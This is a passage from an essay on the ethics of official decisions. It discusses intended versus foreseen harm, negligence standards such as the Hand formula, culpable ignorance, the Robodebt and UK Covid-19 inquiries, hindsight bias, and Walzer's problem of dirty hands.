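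The example of the family is powerful. Executing a murderer's son is wrong because he has done nothing to deserve punishment. The officials' aims don't make it any better or worse, even if every official involved hopes only to save lives.

### What American courts ask

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered a written test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., which black applicants failed about four times as often as white ones. The Court held that a disproportionate effect on one race does not make a government's policy unconstitutional unless there is also a discriminatory purpose. It held this partly because a rule about effects alone would have put in doubt the many taxes, licences and welfare rules that weigh more heavily on the average black citizen than on the average white one.

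Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, the Court defined a discriminatory purpose as adopting a law "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" that harm. Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute preference for many civil service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, got the second-highest mark in an examination for a post but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. The Court upheld the preference, even though the legislators must have known that it would keep women out of good jobs.

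This is nearly the distinction between an intended effect and a foreseen side effect, applied to a legislature. It raises the problem that Enoch described, since judges have to find one purpose behind many votes. They look for evidence in the history of the decision, departures from normal procedure, and the effects themselves. If they find that a forbidden purpose played a part, the government can still defend itself by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway. The imaginary parliament's vaccination programme would meet that standard, because without the 30 hostile members it would still have passed by 170 votes to 100.

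The legal scholar Richard Fallon nevertheless found the case law on forbidden legislative intent confused and contradictory, as Dorf (2016) reports in *Reconsidering Double Effect*. Fallon proposed that a bad intent should never be enough to strike down a law, but should sometimes lead judges to examine the law more strictly. This approach would suit the reading test for voters. The legislature's hostility would give judges a reason to distrust its claim to want an informed electorate, and they would then decide whether the law could be justified.

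Some American statutes make effects matter more directly, under a doctrine called disparate impact. Under federal employment law, if an employer's test disproportionately excludes one race or sex, the employer must show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose by refusing an alternative that would work as well and exclude fewer people. Nobody has to prove that the employer meant to exclude anyone, because the employer has to explain the harm itself, as in Duff's example of the dented car.

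The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same policy. Suppose the health minister puts every vaccination clinic in a city because it is cheaper, knowing that most of a rural minority will go unvaccinated. Under *Feeney* she has done nothing unconstitutional. Under a disparate-impact rule she would have to show that she had a good reason and that no affordable alternative, such as a few mobile clinics, would have reached more of the minority.

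The federal government has recently turned against disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give their enforcement low priority. He argued that such rules push employers into balancing their staff by race to avoid lawsuits. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive its funds, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed to remove its own. The Justice Department's repeal matters especially because only the government could enforce those regulations, the Supreme Court having ruled in 2001 that private citizens could not sue under regulations of that kind.

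None of these measures changed *Davis* or *Feeney*, which interpret the Constitution. A president or an agency also cannot repeal the employment rule, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991 and which covers public and private employers. A woman excluded by a city's hiring test can therefore still sue without the government's support and require the city to justify the test.

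## What counts as foreseeable

A harm is foreseeable if an official ought to have expected it, whether or not she did. For example, if a city adopts a hiring test without checking how many women pass it, and most women fail, that result is foreseeable.

Thomas Aquinas proposed an early version of the standard in the *Summa Theologica*. He held that a bad consequence makes an act worse if the person foresaw it and went ahead anyway. An unforeseen consequence also makes the act worse if it usually follows from acts of that kind, but not if it follows rarely and by accident. This exception for rare consequences is too lenient for officials, because a policy can repeat the same act so many times that a rare harm becomes almost certain. If a vaccination programme gives a million injections, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, the chance that nobody dies is less than 1 in 20,000.

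A harm can also be foreseeable in outline but not in detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that the foreseeable risk of a child burning himself on a lamp was enough for liability, even though the explosion was unforeseeable.

### From purpose to negligence

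The Model Penal Code (1962), which many American states have drawn on, grades a person's attitude to harm in four steps. Each could apply to a health minister:

- Purpose: she orders the programme so that members of a minority will die.
- Knowledge: she is practically certain that ten people will die, but does not aim at their deaths.
- Recklessness: she knows that a batch may be contaminated and uses it anyway, although a clean batch will arrive on Thursday.
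- Negligence: she does not know about the contamination, but would have known if she had read the report on her desk.

The minister in the original example knows that ten people will die, so she ranks above a reckless minister on this scale, even though she may have done nothing wrong. This can happen because the Code includes unjustifiable risk in its definitions of recklessness and negligence, but not in its definitions of purpose and knowledge. Someone who knowingly causes harm therefore has to offer a justification separately.

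English judges have disagreed about whether someone who foresees a likely death intends it. Mrs Hyam set fire to the house of a rival, Mrs Booth, to frighten her into leaving town, and two of Mrs Booth's children died. Duff reports that Lord Diplock saw no legal difference between wanting a death and knowing that one was likely in crimes of this kind. Lord Hailsham thought this would make a surgeon guilty of intending to kill any patient likely to die from a risky operation, which is absurd. In *Moloney* (1985), the House of Lords decided that foreseeing a probable death is only evidence of intending it.

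The line between recklessness and negligence is especially important for officials. It depends on whether they knew of a risk, and a minister can avoid knowing by telling her staff to keep bad news from her. Criminal courts often treat people who suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it as if they knew it. An official who never suspected anything is harder to judge, because that requires deciding how careful she should have been.

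### The Hand formula

The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a dispute about a barge that the American judge Learned Hand (1947) had to settle. In January 1944 the barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a pier in New York after men from a tug adjusted its ropes. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody noticed the leak.

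Hand had to decide whether it was careless to leave the barge unattended. He said that this depended on the probability that she would break away (*P*), the loss if she did (*L*), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is careless if he omits a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand applied the formula without numbers. He concluded that someone should have been aboard during working hours because the crowded, busy harbour made an accident fairly likely. He also treated the attendant's made-up story as evidence that the attendant had no excuse for his absence.

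Suppose the vaccination minister could order a safety check that costs 2 million and would cut the vaccine deaths from ten to four. If a life is worth 5 million, the check prevents a loss of 6 × 5 = 30 million, far more than it costs, so skipping it is negligent. Even if the check had only a one in ten chance of working, it would prevent an expected loss of 3 million, which is still more than it costs, so she should order it.

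The formula should be applied to each precaution separately. Suppose another check, costing 25 million, would prevent the remaining four deaths, a loss of 20 million. By Hand's test, it is not negligent to skip this check because it costs more than the loss it prevents, even though the two checks together would cost 27 million and prevent a loss of 50 million.

The answer depends heavily on the value of a life, which the formula does not supply. At 300,000 per life, the cheaper check would prevent a loss of only 1.8 million, and skipping it would be acceptable. Hand recognized that burdens are not always financial. He said that the barge must not become the attendant's "prison", but he did not say how to weigh the attendant's time ashore against the cargo of flour.

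The formula also leaves out who bears the burden and who suffers the loss. If the cheaper check cost 40 million instead of 2 million, it would fail the test. But that is only 40 for each of the million inhabitants, many of whom might think they owed it to the six people who would otherwise die. More seriously, the formula leaves out rights. Forcibly removing ten people's livers to make a vaccine has a burden of 50 million, at 5 million per life, and prevents 360 deaths worth 1,800 million. Under the formula, a minister who refused to do this would be negligent, though nobody would call the refusal negligent.

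Finally, the formula applies equally to a minister who knew about the cheap check and one who had never heard of it, because both failed to take a precaution they should have taken. It does not determine whether both deserve blame.

### Culpable ignorance

In "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He does not know about the danger because he has not read the journal that explained it. Smith called this failure a "benighting act" because it leaves the person in the dark when he later does harm. She asked whether he is to blame for the baby's injury or only for not reading the journal. If another doctor also leaves the journal unread but never treats such a baby, it is hard to say that his choices were any better.

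Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that much less ignorance is culpable than people think. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If someone does wrong out of ignorance, she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for being ignorant.
2. She is to blame for being ignorant only if her ignorance results from an earlier wrong for which she is to blame, such as not reading a report.
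3. She is to blame for that earlier wrong only if she knew it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing.
4. Therefore, blame for acting in ignorance must go back to something she did while knowing that it was wrong.

Suppose the minister skipped the trial report because a trusted predecessor had told her that the summary covered everything important, and it never occurred to her to doubt him. She never knowingly did anything wrong, so on this argument she is not to blame for the deaths. Rosen adds that we can rarely tell whether someone knowingly did wrong in the past, so we should rarely be confident that anyone is to blame.

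William FitzPatrick replied that people can be to blame for ignorance that results from vices such as laziness or arrogance, if they could have corrected it and could reasonably have been expected to do so. This reply is especially convincing when applied to officials, because inquiring is part of their job. A health minister, unlike a passer-by, has accepted a job that includes reading vaccine trials, or appointing competent people to read them and listening to their advice.

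Rosen could accept that she had this duty and still ask whether she knew she was neglecting it. On his theory, she can be blamed if she knew, but she is excused if it slipped her mind. That second verdict makes the theory hard to believe. Most people would blame a surgeon who forgot to count the swabs before closing a wound, without first asking whether he had decided to forget.

But the duty to inquire has limits. A minister may receive hundreds of documents a week and cannot read them all. She can be expected to have a system for bringing the dangerous ones to her attention, and to ask questions when something looks wrong. Rosen and Zimmerman's argument is also only about blame. Even if it succeeds, a minister who knew nothing still has to explain why, and a parliament may remove her for incompetence without deciding how much she is to blame.

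### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme is a real case for testing what counts as foreseeable. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, the scheme was unlawful, pursued thousands of people for debts, many of which they did not owe, and was linked to a number of suicides.

The scheme went wrong because officials took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while on benefits, so the government told her to pay money back. Anyone who knew that many welfare recipients work irregularly could have predicted such mistakes.

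A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging was inconsistent with the law. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had been told in early 2015 that the proposal would need new legislation. The version of the proposal that went to Cabinet left out the warning, and Holmes criticised Morrison for not asking why. He rejected her findings.

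Holmes referred Morrison and five officials to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. Curtis's *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* reports that the NACC said it could not impose sanctions or make recommendations that the Royal Commission would not already have made. The NACC later reversed that decision and published its findings on 11 March 2026 (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026).

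The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of another department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. The Commission cleared the other four of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

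The two officials are easy cases on Rosen and Zimmerman's theory, since people who intentionally mislead others normally know it is wrong. Morrison's case is harder. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption body blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. This resembles the forged vaccine trial, which would excuse a minister who relied on it. But if Holmes was right that Morrison had seen the warning a few weeks before, he also had a specific reason to ask what had happened to it. Bad advice reduces a minister's blame for not knowing something, but it is less of an excuse for ignoring a warning he has already had.

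The two bodies were also answering different questions. The anti-corruption body was looking for corrupt conduct, and a finding that someone was not corrupt does not show that he took enough care. The Greens, an Australian political party, complained that the scheme's "architects" had "walked away scot-free", according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026), and they may be right about the lack of penalties.

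What officials could foresee also changed over time. In 2015 they had to work out for themselves that averaging would produce false debts. By 2017 the complaints had prompted the Ombudsman's investigation, so officials could learn about the false debts from the people who had received them. Even if an official had an excuse for carelessly approving the scheme in 2015, that excuse would not cover defending it in 2017.

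### Hindsight and outcome bias

People who judge an official usually know how things turned out, which makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who had not learned the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In another experiment, he asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, but they still could not ignore it. Many later studies have found the same bias, and a large 2021 replication reproduced Fischhoff's result.

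Hindsight can make a reasonable decision look negligent. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Of those deciding beforehand, 24% thought the precaution was necessary. Of those told that a flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent, 57% thought it should have taken the precaution.

The same could happen to the minister who went ahead despite a 10% chance of a manufacturing fault. She should have cancelled the programme only if that chance was above about 37%. If a thousand people then die, a member of the public who now feels that a fault was 40% likely will conclude that she was reckless.

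Outcome bias is slightly different in that people know what the risk was but still think worse of a decision that turned out badly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) asked students to rate a surgeon's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition, when 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated the decision more highly if the patient lived. Even students who said that outcomes should not affect such judgements let outcomes affect theirs. The first of the original experiments had only 20 students, but a 2023 replication with 692 people found the effect again.

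Outcomes can still be evidence of how careful a policymaker was. Suppose half of all ministers check vaccine factories carefully, leaving a 1% chance of a fault, and the other half barely check them, leaving a 20% chance. If a fault occurs and we know nothing else about the minister, the probability that she was careless rises from 50% to about 95%. A disaster is therefore a good reason to investigate her. But once investigators have seen her inspection records, they should judge her by those records, because the disaster adds little further evidence of how careful she was.

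### Effects that nobody can predict

Even someone free of hindsight bias could not have predicted most of a policy's effects. James Lenman (2000) imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Sparing her seems obviously right, yet it contributed to the Holocaust. Lenman argued that almost any significant act changes who meets whom, and so which people are later born, with enormous effects that nobody could foresee. He thought this was a serious problem for consequentialists, because they can foresee only a tiny part of the effects they say matter.

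Hilary Greaves (2016) replied that some of this ignorance is harmless. The 350 people whom the minister saves may have a murderer among their descendants, but they may equally have a great doctor, and the same would have been true of the people born if the 350 had died. Since the minister has no reason to expect either more than the other, these possibilities cancel out when she compares the expected results.

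Greaves is more troubled by another kind of ignorance, which she calls complex cluelessness, where people have reasons to expect important effects in both directions but cannot tell how strong those reasons are. A quick vaccination programme may lead the public to trust vaccines, which would save lives in the next epidemic. But the ten deaths may start a movement against vaccination that lasts for decades. There is evidence for both effects, and they could be larger than the 350 lives saved.

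The minister can be answerable for a loss of public trust even though it would be unfair to blame her for guessing wrong about it, because she could have consulted people who study public trust, published the risk in advance, and planned for a loss of confidence. Cases that are hard for consequentialists are therefore somewhat easier for a theory of answerability, which does not require her to know the total effect her policy will ever have.

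### Other people's wrongdoing

Officials often say that someone else caused the harm. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a version of this idea in *Causation in the Law*, arguing that when a person freely and deliberately chooses to cause harm, we normally treat that choice as the cause and do not trace the harm back to whoever gave him the opportunity.

Judge Learned Hand reviewed earlier decisions about drifting boats before he gave his formula for negligence. In one, boys had maliciously untied a power boat, and the court did not hold its owner liable for having no watchman. In another, dockworkers cast off some of a boat's lines while its attendant was ashore for breakfast. The court found fault because the attendant must have known that the dockworkers were apt to do this. In the case before him, Hand likewise thought that the owner of the barge *Anna C* should have expected careless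 work in such a busy harbour.

Governments sometimes have to guard against deliberate crimes too. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), three officers were supposed to be supervising young offenders on an island, but the boys escaped one night and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable if its officers had been careless, even though the boys caused the damage deliberately. The officers' job was to stop them, and it was obvious that boys trying to leave an island would look for a boat. Weber similarly thought that a politician has no right to assume that people are good.

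If officials took the blame for every crime they could foresee, criminals could easily control them. Suppose a dictator will hand over a vaccine only if a minister's government executes an exile. The minister can foresee that he will let people die if she refuses, and she should explain her refusal to their families. But her foresight alone does not make her culpable for his decision to withhold the vaccine. It helps to ask whether her office gave her the job of preventing that wrong and whether she had a permissible way to do it.

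### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

All these difficulties arise in the second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published on 20 November 2025, which covers political decisions about the pandemic. Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, says in *Module 2 Report* that ministers must be judged in context, because they worked under extreme pressure and at first had little data. But she describes the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late".

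Hallett's main criticisms are about particular dates. The government's scientific advisory group met as early as 22 January 2020 (Hallett 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). She thinks the warning signs were there once advisers knew that the virus had left China and was causing more serious illness than officially acknowledged. She calls February a lost month. Graham Medley, one of the advisers, had said in evidence that it was clear in February that the health service would be overwhelmed (BBC News, *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*). By 13 March, it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*). The government advised people to reduce social contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

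Hallett accepts that ministers had no choice by then, but says their own earlier acts and omissions had left them none. Anscombe made the same objection to Truman's defenders. Hallett is harsher about the autumn, when ministers had better data, and calls the repetition of the same failings "inexcusable". She seems right to apply a stricter standard. The February warnings may look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, but by the autumn ministers had already lived through one wave.

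She also calls the arrival of a more transmissible variant in late 2020 "entirely foreseeable". It is plausible that some such variant was foreseeable, as it was that some burn from the lamps in Edinburgh was. Nobody could have predicted that this variant would emerge in Kent that autumn, but ministers did not need to know that to plan for one.

The most controversial claim is that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The number comes from an Imperial College London model. In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Johnston (2026) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson say the model relies on untestable assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading and how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions. They also say it mixes the effect of the law with that of voluntary caution,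 since many people were already staying at home before 23 March.

A calculation much cruder than the Imperial model shows why this matters. If 23,000 is 48% of the deaths, there were about 48,000 in total. Suppose locking down a week earlier shrinks the whole wave by the same factor that infections would have grown by in that week. If infections double in a week, the earlier lockdown prevents half the deaths, or 24,000. If they double every three and a half days, it prevents three quarters, or 36,000. But if voluntary caution has already slowed growth to 30% a week, it prevents only about 11,000.

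The UK's statistics regulator also criticised the Inquiry for writing in its executive summary that modelling had "established" the figure. The Inquiry admitted that the word was "too definitive" but did not withdraw the estimate.

The 23,000 figure is an estimate, as the critics rightly say, but it matters more for measuring the harm from the delay than for deciding whether ministers could have foreseen any. They did not need it to know that waiting would cost lives, because infections were growing exponentially and, on Hallett's account, they had clear advice about this by mid-March. Much still depends on exactly what the advisers recommended and when, since a minister who follows competent advice has a better excuse than one who ignores it.

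An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) complains that the Inquiry ignored studies that found that lockdown's costs far exceeded its benefits. It also calls Hallett inconsistent for saying that she does not advocate lockdowns while wishing that this one had come sooner, but a doctor can hope to avoid an operation and still think that, if it has to happen, it should happen early. The complaint about costs is stronger, because Hand's test requires an estimate of the burden as well as the loss, and a figure for deaths alone cannot show that a policy was negligent. But a study of whether to have a lockdown does not establish whether an unavoidable one should start on 16 or 23 March. Hallett also thinks that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. If she is right, acting earlier could have reduced the burden as well as the deaths.

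Some harms of the lockdown were easy to predict. Ministers could hardly doubt that closing schools would interrupt children's education, even if they had no idea how the lockdown would affect society in 2060. Hallett says that none of the governments examined effects such as lost schooling seriously enough.

*Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes* (Ireland, 2025) reports that the Inquiry attributed the slowness of Boris Johnson, then the prime minister, partly to misleading reassurances from others and partly to his own optimism and attention to other matters. The reassurances are a fair excuse for part of the delay, but his optimism is a weak one, because a prime minister's job includes asking what will happen if he is wrong.

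Ministers may not be able to plead ignorance of one kind of harm. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 14 December 2023* (2023), a barrister recalled in closing submissions that the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, had accepted that differences in death rates between ethnic groups were foreseeable. The barrister added that Johnson had said the government knew about them very early on. If so, these deaths were foreseen, not merely foreseeable, and ministers have to explain why they did not do more to prevent them.

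## Dirty hands and tragic choices

The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Political Action* (1973) that an official's choice of the best available policy may be "exactly the right thing to do in utilitarian terms" and still leave him guilty of a moral wrong.

Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In the play, a communist leader named Hoederer says he has plunged his hands into filth and blood, and asks a younger comrade whether he thinks he can govern innocently. Walzer thinks nobody can. An official who refuses to get his hands dirty may fail in the duties of his office.

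### The ward boss and the bombs

Walzer imagines a decent man running in an election that he ought to win. To win, he has to promise the contracts for building schools over the next four years to a dishonest ward boss who controls a block of votes. He has good reasons to refuse. Some people support him because they believe he doesn't make such deals, and he suspects that he is tempted because he is ambitious. Walzer thinks that if enough depends on the election, we should hope the man makes the deal anyway. We should also want him to make it, rather than someone without scruples, because he knows it is wrong.

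Another politician wins office by promising to end a long colonial war. He goes to the colony's capital to negotiate with the rebels, and learns that bombs in apartment buildings around the city are set to explode within 24 hours. His forces have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, and often said so during his campaign, but he orders his men to torture the prisoner.

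Walzer thinks that a politician who has done something he himself believes to be wrong should believe that he is guilty, and not merely feel sad. In his view, the politician's willingness to admit his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is good enough for politics and not too good for it. St Augustine's melancholy soldier is in a different position. He knows that his war is just and that killing is terrible all the same, but Augustine did not think that killing in a just war was wrong, so the soldier has a reason to feel sad and no reason to feel guilty.

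Torture is a risky example, because real officials rarely know that a prisoner has the information or that he will tell the truth in time. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt that the order to torture was the best thing to do, but it doesn't affect Walzer's claim about what follows if it was.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* reports that Walzer later became stricter, allowing such acts only when the survival of a whole community is at stake. By that standard, the deal with the ward boss is simply corrupt, and a few hidden bombs would not justify torture.

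### Can utilitarians explain the guilt?

Walzer considers three ways a utilitarian might deny that these politicians are guilty. One is to say that officials should judge each decision on its own, by the available alternatives and the likely results. On this view, an official who does so in good faith can make a mistake but can't commit a crime, and he has no inhibitions to overcome. Walzer replies that nobody lives like this. People share moral rules with others, feel constrained by them, and have to explain themselves when they break them.

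A more careful utilitarian accepts moral rules, but only as guidelines that summarise what has worked before. On this view, a sensible official ignores a guideline when it gives bad results, and may even be proud of having had the nerve. Walzer answers that people who break moral rules don't talk this way, because they offer excuses as well as justifications. When Hamlet tells his mother "I must be cruel only to be kind", he justifies his harshness by claiming it will do good and excuses it by pleading that he has no choice, but he doesn't deny that he is being cruel.

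The philosopher R. M. Hare offered a subtler explanation, that guilt is useful. People who calculate consequences too readily make mistakes, so it is better if they value moral rules a little too highly and feel guilty when they break them. Walzer objects that if a politician accepts that he feels guilty only because such feelings have good results, he has no reason to believe that he is guilty, and the feeling will probably fade.

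He adds the example of firing squads in which some of the men receive rifles loaded with blanks, so that none knows whether he killed the prisoner. If the execution is just, this is a kind trick, because it spares innocent men some pain. But suppose one of them believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part for some overriding political reason. If the blanks comfort that man, he cannot have taken his belief very seriously.

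These observations about how guilt works are good, but they don't prove that the politician is guilty. A belief can be useful, and hard to keep once one sees why it is useful, and still be false. For example, a child who stops believing in ghosts may lose a useful fear of the cellar. Walzer's main evidence is how people talk and feel when they break rules, and a utilitarian can reply that those people are mistaken.

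### Does any wrong remain?

The philosopher Kai Nielsen considers Walzer's view confused, since it seems to imply that the same act is both wrong and not wrong. In *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007), Nielsen asks whether politicians who take horrible measures to avoid worse evils are guilty of moral crimes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that someone who has to choose between two evils should always choose the lesser. She will probably feel guilty afterwards, but feeling guilty is not the same as being guilty. Nielsen calls himself a "weak consequentialist" and not a utilitarian, though the distinction makes little difference on this point.

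Nielsen is right about feelings. Survivors of shipwrecks often feel guilty for having lived, and nobody concludes that they did something wrong.

The charge of contradiction is weaker. In *Dirty Hands Defended* (2023), Eggert argues that a duty does not disappear when it gives way to a more urgent one. In an example of Joel Feinberg's, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He does the right thing, but he still owes the owner for the furniture because it was not his. Similarly, the threat from the bombs does not cancel the prisoner's right not to be tortured. One can therefore say without contradiction that the politician chose the best option and wronged the prisoner by choosing it.

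Nielsen could reply that the hiker owes the cabin's owner money, not repentance. By the same reasoning, a politician who compensates the prisoner need not feel guilty. (Walzer mentions a similar suggestion by Robert Nozick, that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations.) But money alone seems inadequate for the prisoner. Suppose he had argued against the bombing at rebel meetings, a possibility that Walzer allows. A cheque would satisfy most cabin owners, but it would insult this man unless it came with an admission that the state had violated his rights.

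So Nielsen is probably wrong that only a feeling remains, but Walzer goes too far when he calls the politician a criminal. If torture really was the best option, and the politician did nothing to cause the crisis, it is hard to say what his fault was. He wronged the prisoner, has to answer to him, and owes him more than money, but he may not deserve blame.

The philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls the feeling that suits such a person "tragic remorse". Regret would be too weak, because the person has violated somebody's rights, and ordinary remorse would imply that he should have acted differently. De Wijze's term seems more accurate than Walzer's "guilt", though some people will still prefer Walzer's word.

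### Who sets the price?

Walzer also compares three pictures of the politician with dirty hands. Machiavelli taught that a ruler must learn "how not to be good". On Walzer's reading, Machiavelli thought cruelty stays bad even when its results are good, because otherwise a ruler would only need to learn a new way of being good. A ruler who uses cruelty successfully still wins glory, and the public forgets his crimes. One who does bad things badly gets no reward, even if he meant well. It bothers Walzer that Machiavelli never describes how a ruler with dirty hands feels about what he has done.

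Max Weber's politician feels his guilt intensely. He knowingly gives up his soul to do good, and suffers for it ever after. Walzer objects that this man sets his own punishment. The politician says nobody can know how much he suffered for doing his duty, and we can't, since his suffering is whatever he says it is. Walzer suspects such people of masochism or hypocrisy, and thinks their crimes should be limited by our capacity for suffering, not theirs.

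Walzer finds Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins* more attractive. Its heroes are Russian terrorists who kill for their cause and accept being executed for it. Walzer compares them to people who break a law on principle and accept the punishment. He says we could treat politicians the same way, honouring them for the good they did and punishing them for the wrong. But there is usually nobody to carry out the punishment.

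In September 2002, as Eggert recounts, Frankfurt's deputy police chief, Wolfgang Daschner, ordered his officers to threaten Magnus Gäfgen with torture. Gäfgen had kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy and would not say where he was. After the threat he told them, but the boy was already dead. A German court convicted Daschner in 2004 but gave him only a suspended fine, partly because he had been trying to save a child. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights criticised the penalty as far too light to deter other officers.

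The two courts' disagreement shows how hard it is to find a penalty that fits. Neil Levy has argued that officials with dirty hands should not be punished at all, because they had no morally acceptable alternative. It seems unfair to ask an official to do something and then punish her for it. But if she knows the penalty in advance, she may break the rule only when she thinks the emergency justifies accepting it. Walzer worries that officials will override moral rules too quickly and too often, and a known penalty would make them hesitate.

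It would also deter officials who care more about their careers than about the people in the apartment buildings. A more modest rule, which avoids some of these problems, would require the official to report what she did, explain it to the person she wronged, and let an independent body decide whether it was necessary. She would then be answerable even if nobody could agree whether she deserved punishment.

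### Must a good politician suffer?

In *Dirty Hands and Suffering* (2019), Tillyris rejects the assumption, shared by Walzer and many of his critics, that a good politician will feel pain over what he has done. If politics dirties people's hands as often as Walzer suggests in his early article, a politician who suffers every time will either become numb or leave. Tillyris mentions Tim Farron, who resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats in 2017, saying that he was torn between living as a faithful Christian and leading a party.

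Tillyris prefers Hoederer, who knows his hands are dirty and is calm about it. Tillyris borrows the philosopher Stuart Hampshire's distinction between guilty knowledge and guilty feelings. An experienced politician expects to have to choose between evils and understands the harm each will do, but she has chosen this life and need not feel torn about it. Tillyris's real-life example is Winston Churchill, who wrote early in the Second World War that only an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers" would bring Hitler down. In Churchill's writings about such decisions, Tillyris finds an awareness of the harm they do, but no anguish or repentance.

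He is right that suffering is a poor test. A surgeon who weeps over every incision is no better than one who doesn't. Voters need a minister to say honestly whom she harmed and why, and she can do that calmly.

But Churchill is not a very reassuring example. Walzer thought that bombing German cities was defensible only early in the war, when a Nazi victory seemed likely, and immoral after that. The bombing went on until 1945, and Churchill questioned it in a memorandum that March, when the war was nearly over. A leader who felt worse about killing civilians might have asked sooner whether it was still necessary. So discomfort may help officials notice the harm they are doing and reconsider it, even if a person can be good at politics without much of it.

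### Are hands dirty after a side effect?

In both of Walzer's cases, the politician uses wrong means, buying votes with public contracts in one and having a man tortured to make him talk in the other. The ten deaths in the vaccination programme are a side effect, so the minister is more like Augustine's soldier. She should grieve for the ten, but if she wronged nobody by ordering the programme, she has nothing to feel guilty about.

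The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein makes a similar distinction. She studied aid agencies in places such as the refugee camps in the Congo, where armed groups exploited the agencies' food and medicine. Staying helped to prolong the fighting, but leaving meant abandoning people in need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rubenstein denies that this is a case of dirty hands, partly because the agencies do not intend harm. She says that they have "spattered hands", because other people commit the wrongs to which the agencies contribute.

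However, it is doubtful that intention separates guilt from sorrow. Eggert grants that a bystander may turn a trolley away from five people and towards one, but thinks he still infringes the one man's right not to be killed, and that remorse, an apology or compensation may be appropriate. The man's death is a side effect, so if Eggert is right, someone can wrong a person without aiming to harm him.

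This does not make the vaccination minister guilty, provided that the ten people knew the injection could kill them and chose to have it, because they then had no claim against her for offering it. By contrast, a minister who imposes trade sanctions on a dictatorship may know that some patients in its hospitals will die for lack of medicine. She doesn't want them to die, but they never agreed to take the risk, and most of the benefit may go to other people. Even if the sanctions prevent a war, the families can say that she sacrificed the patients, and her sadness would not be an adequate reply.

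The vaccination minister could also get her hands dirty by deceiving the public. Suppose she learns that if she announces the fatal reaction, so many people will refuse the vaccine that 100 more will die. If she keeps it secret, fewer people die, so a consequentialist may approve, at least if the secret never comes out. But she has deceived a million people, and the ten who die of the injection never had a chance to refuse it knowing the risk. She still doesn't intend their deaths, but she now owes their families an apology as well as condolences.

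### Tragic choices in public policy

Walzer concentrates on the person who gives the order. *Tragic Choices* (1978), by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, examines the policies that force such choices on people. It covers how societies distribute scarce goods, including treatments that some people will die without, and distinguishes deciding how much of a good to provide from deciding who gets it.

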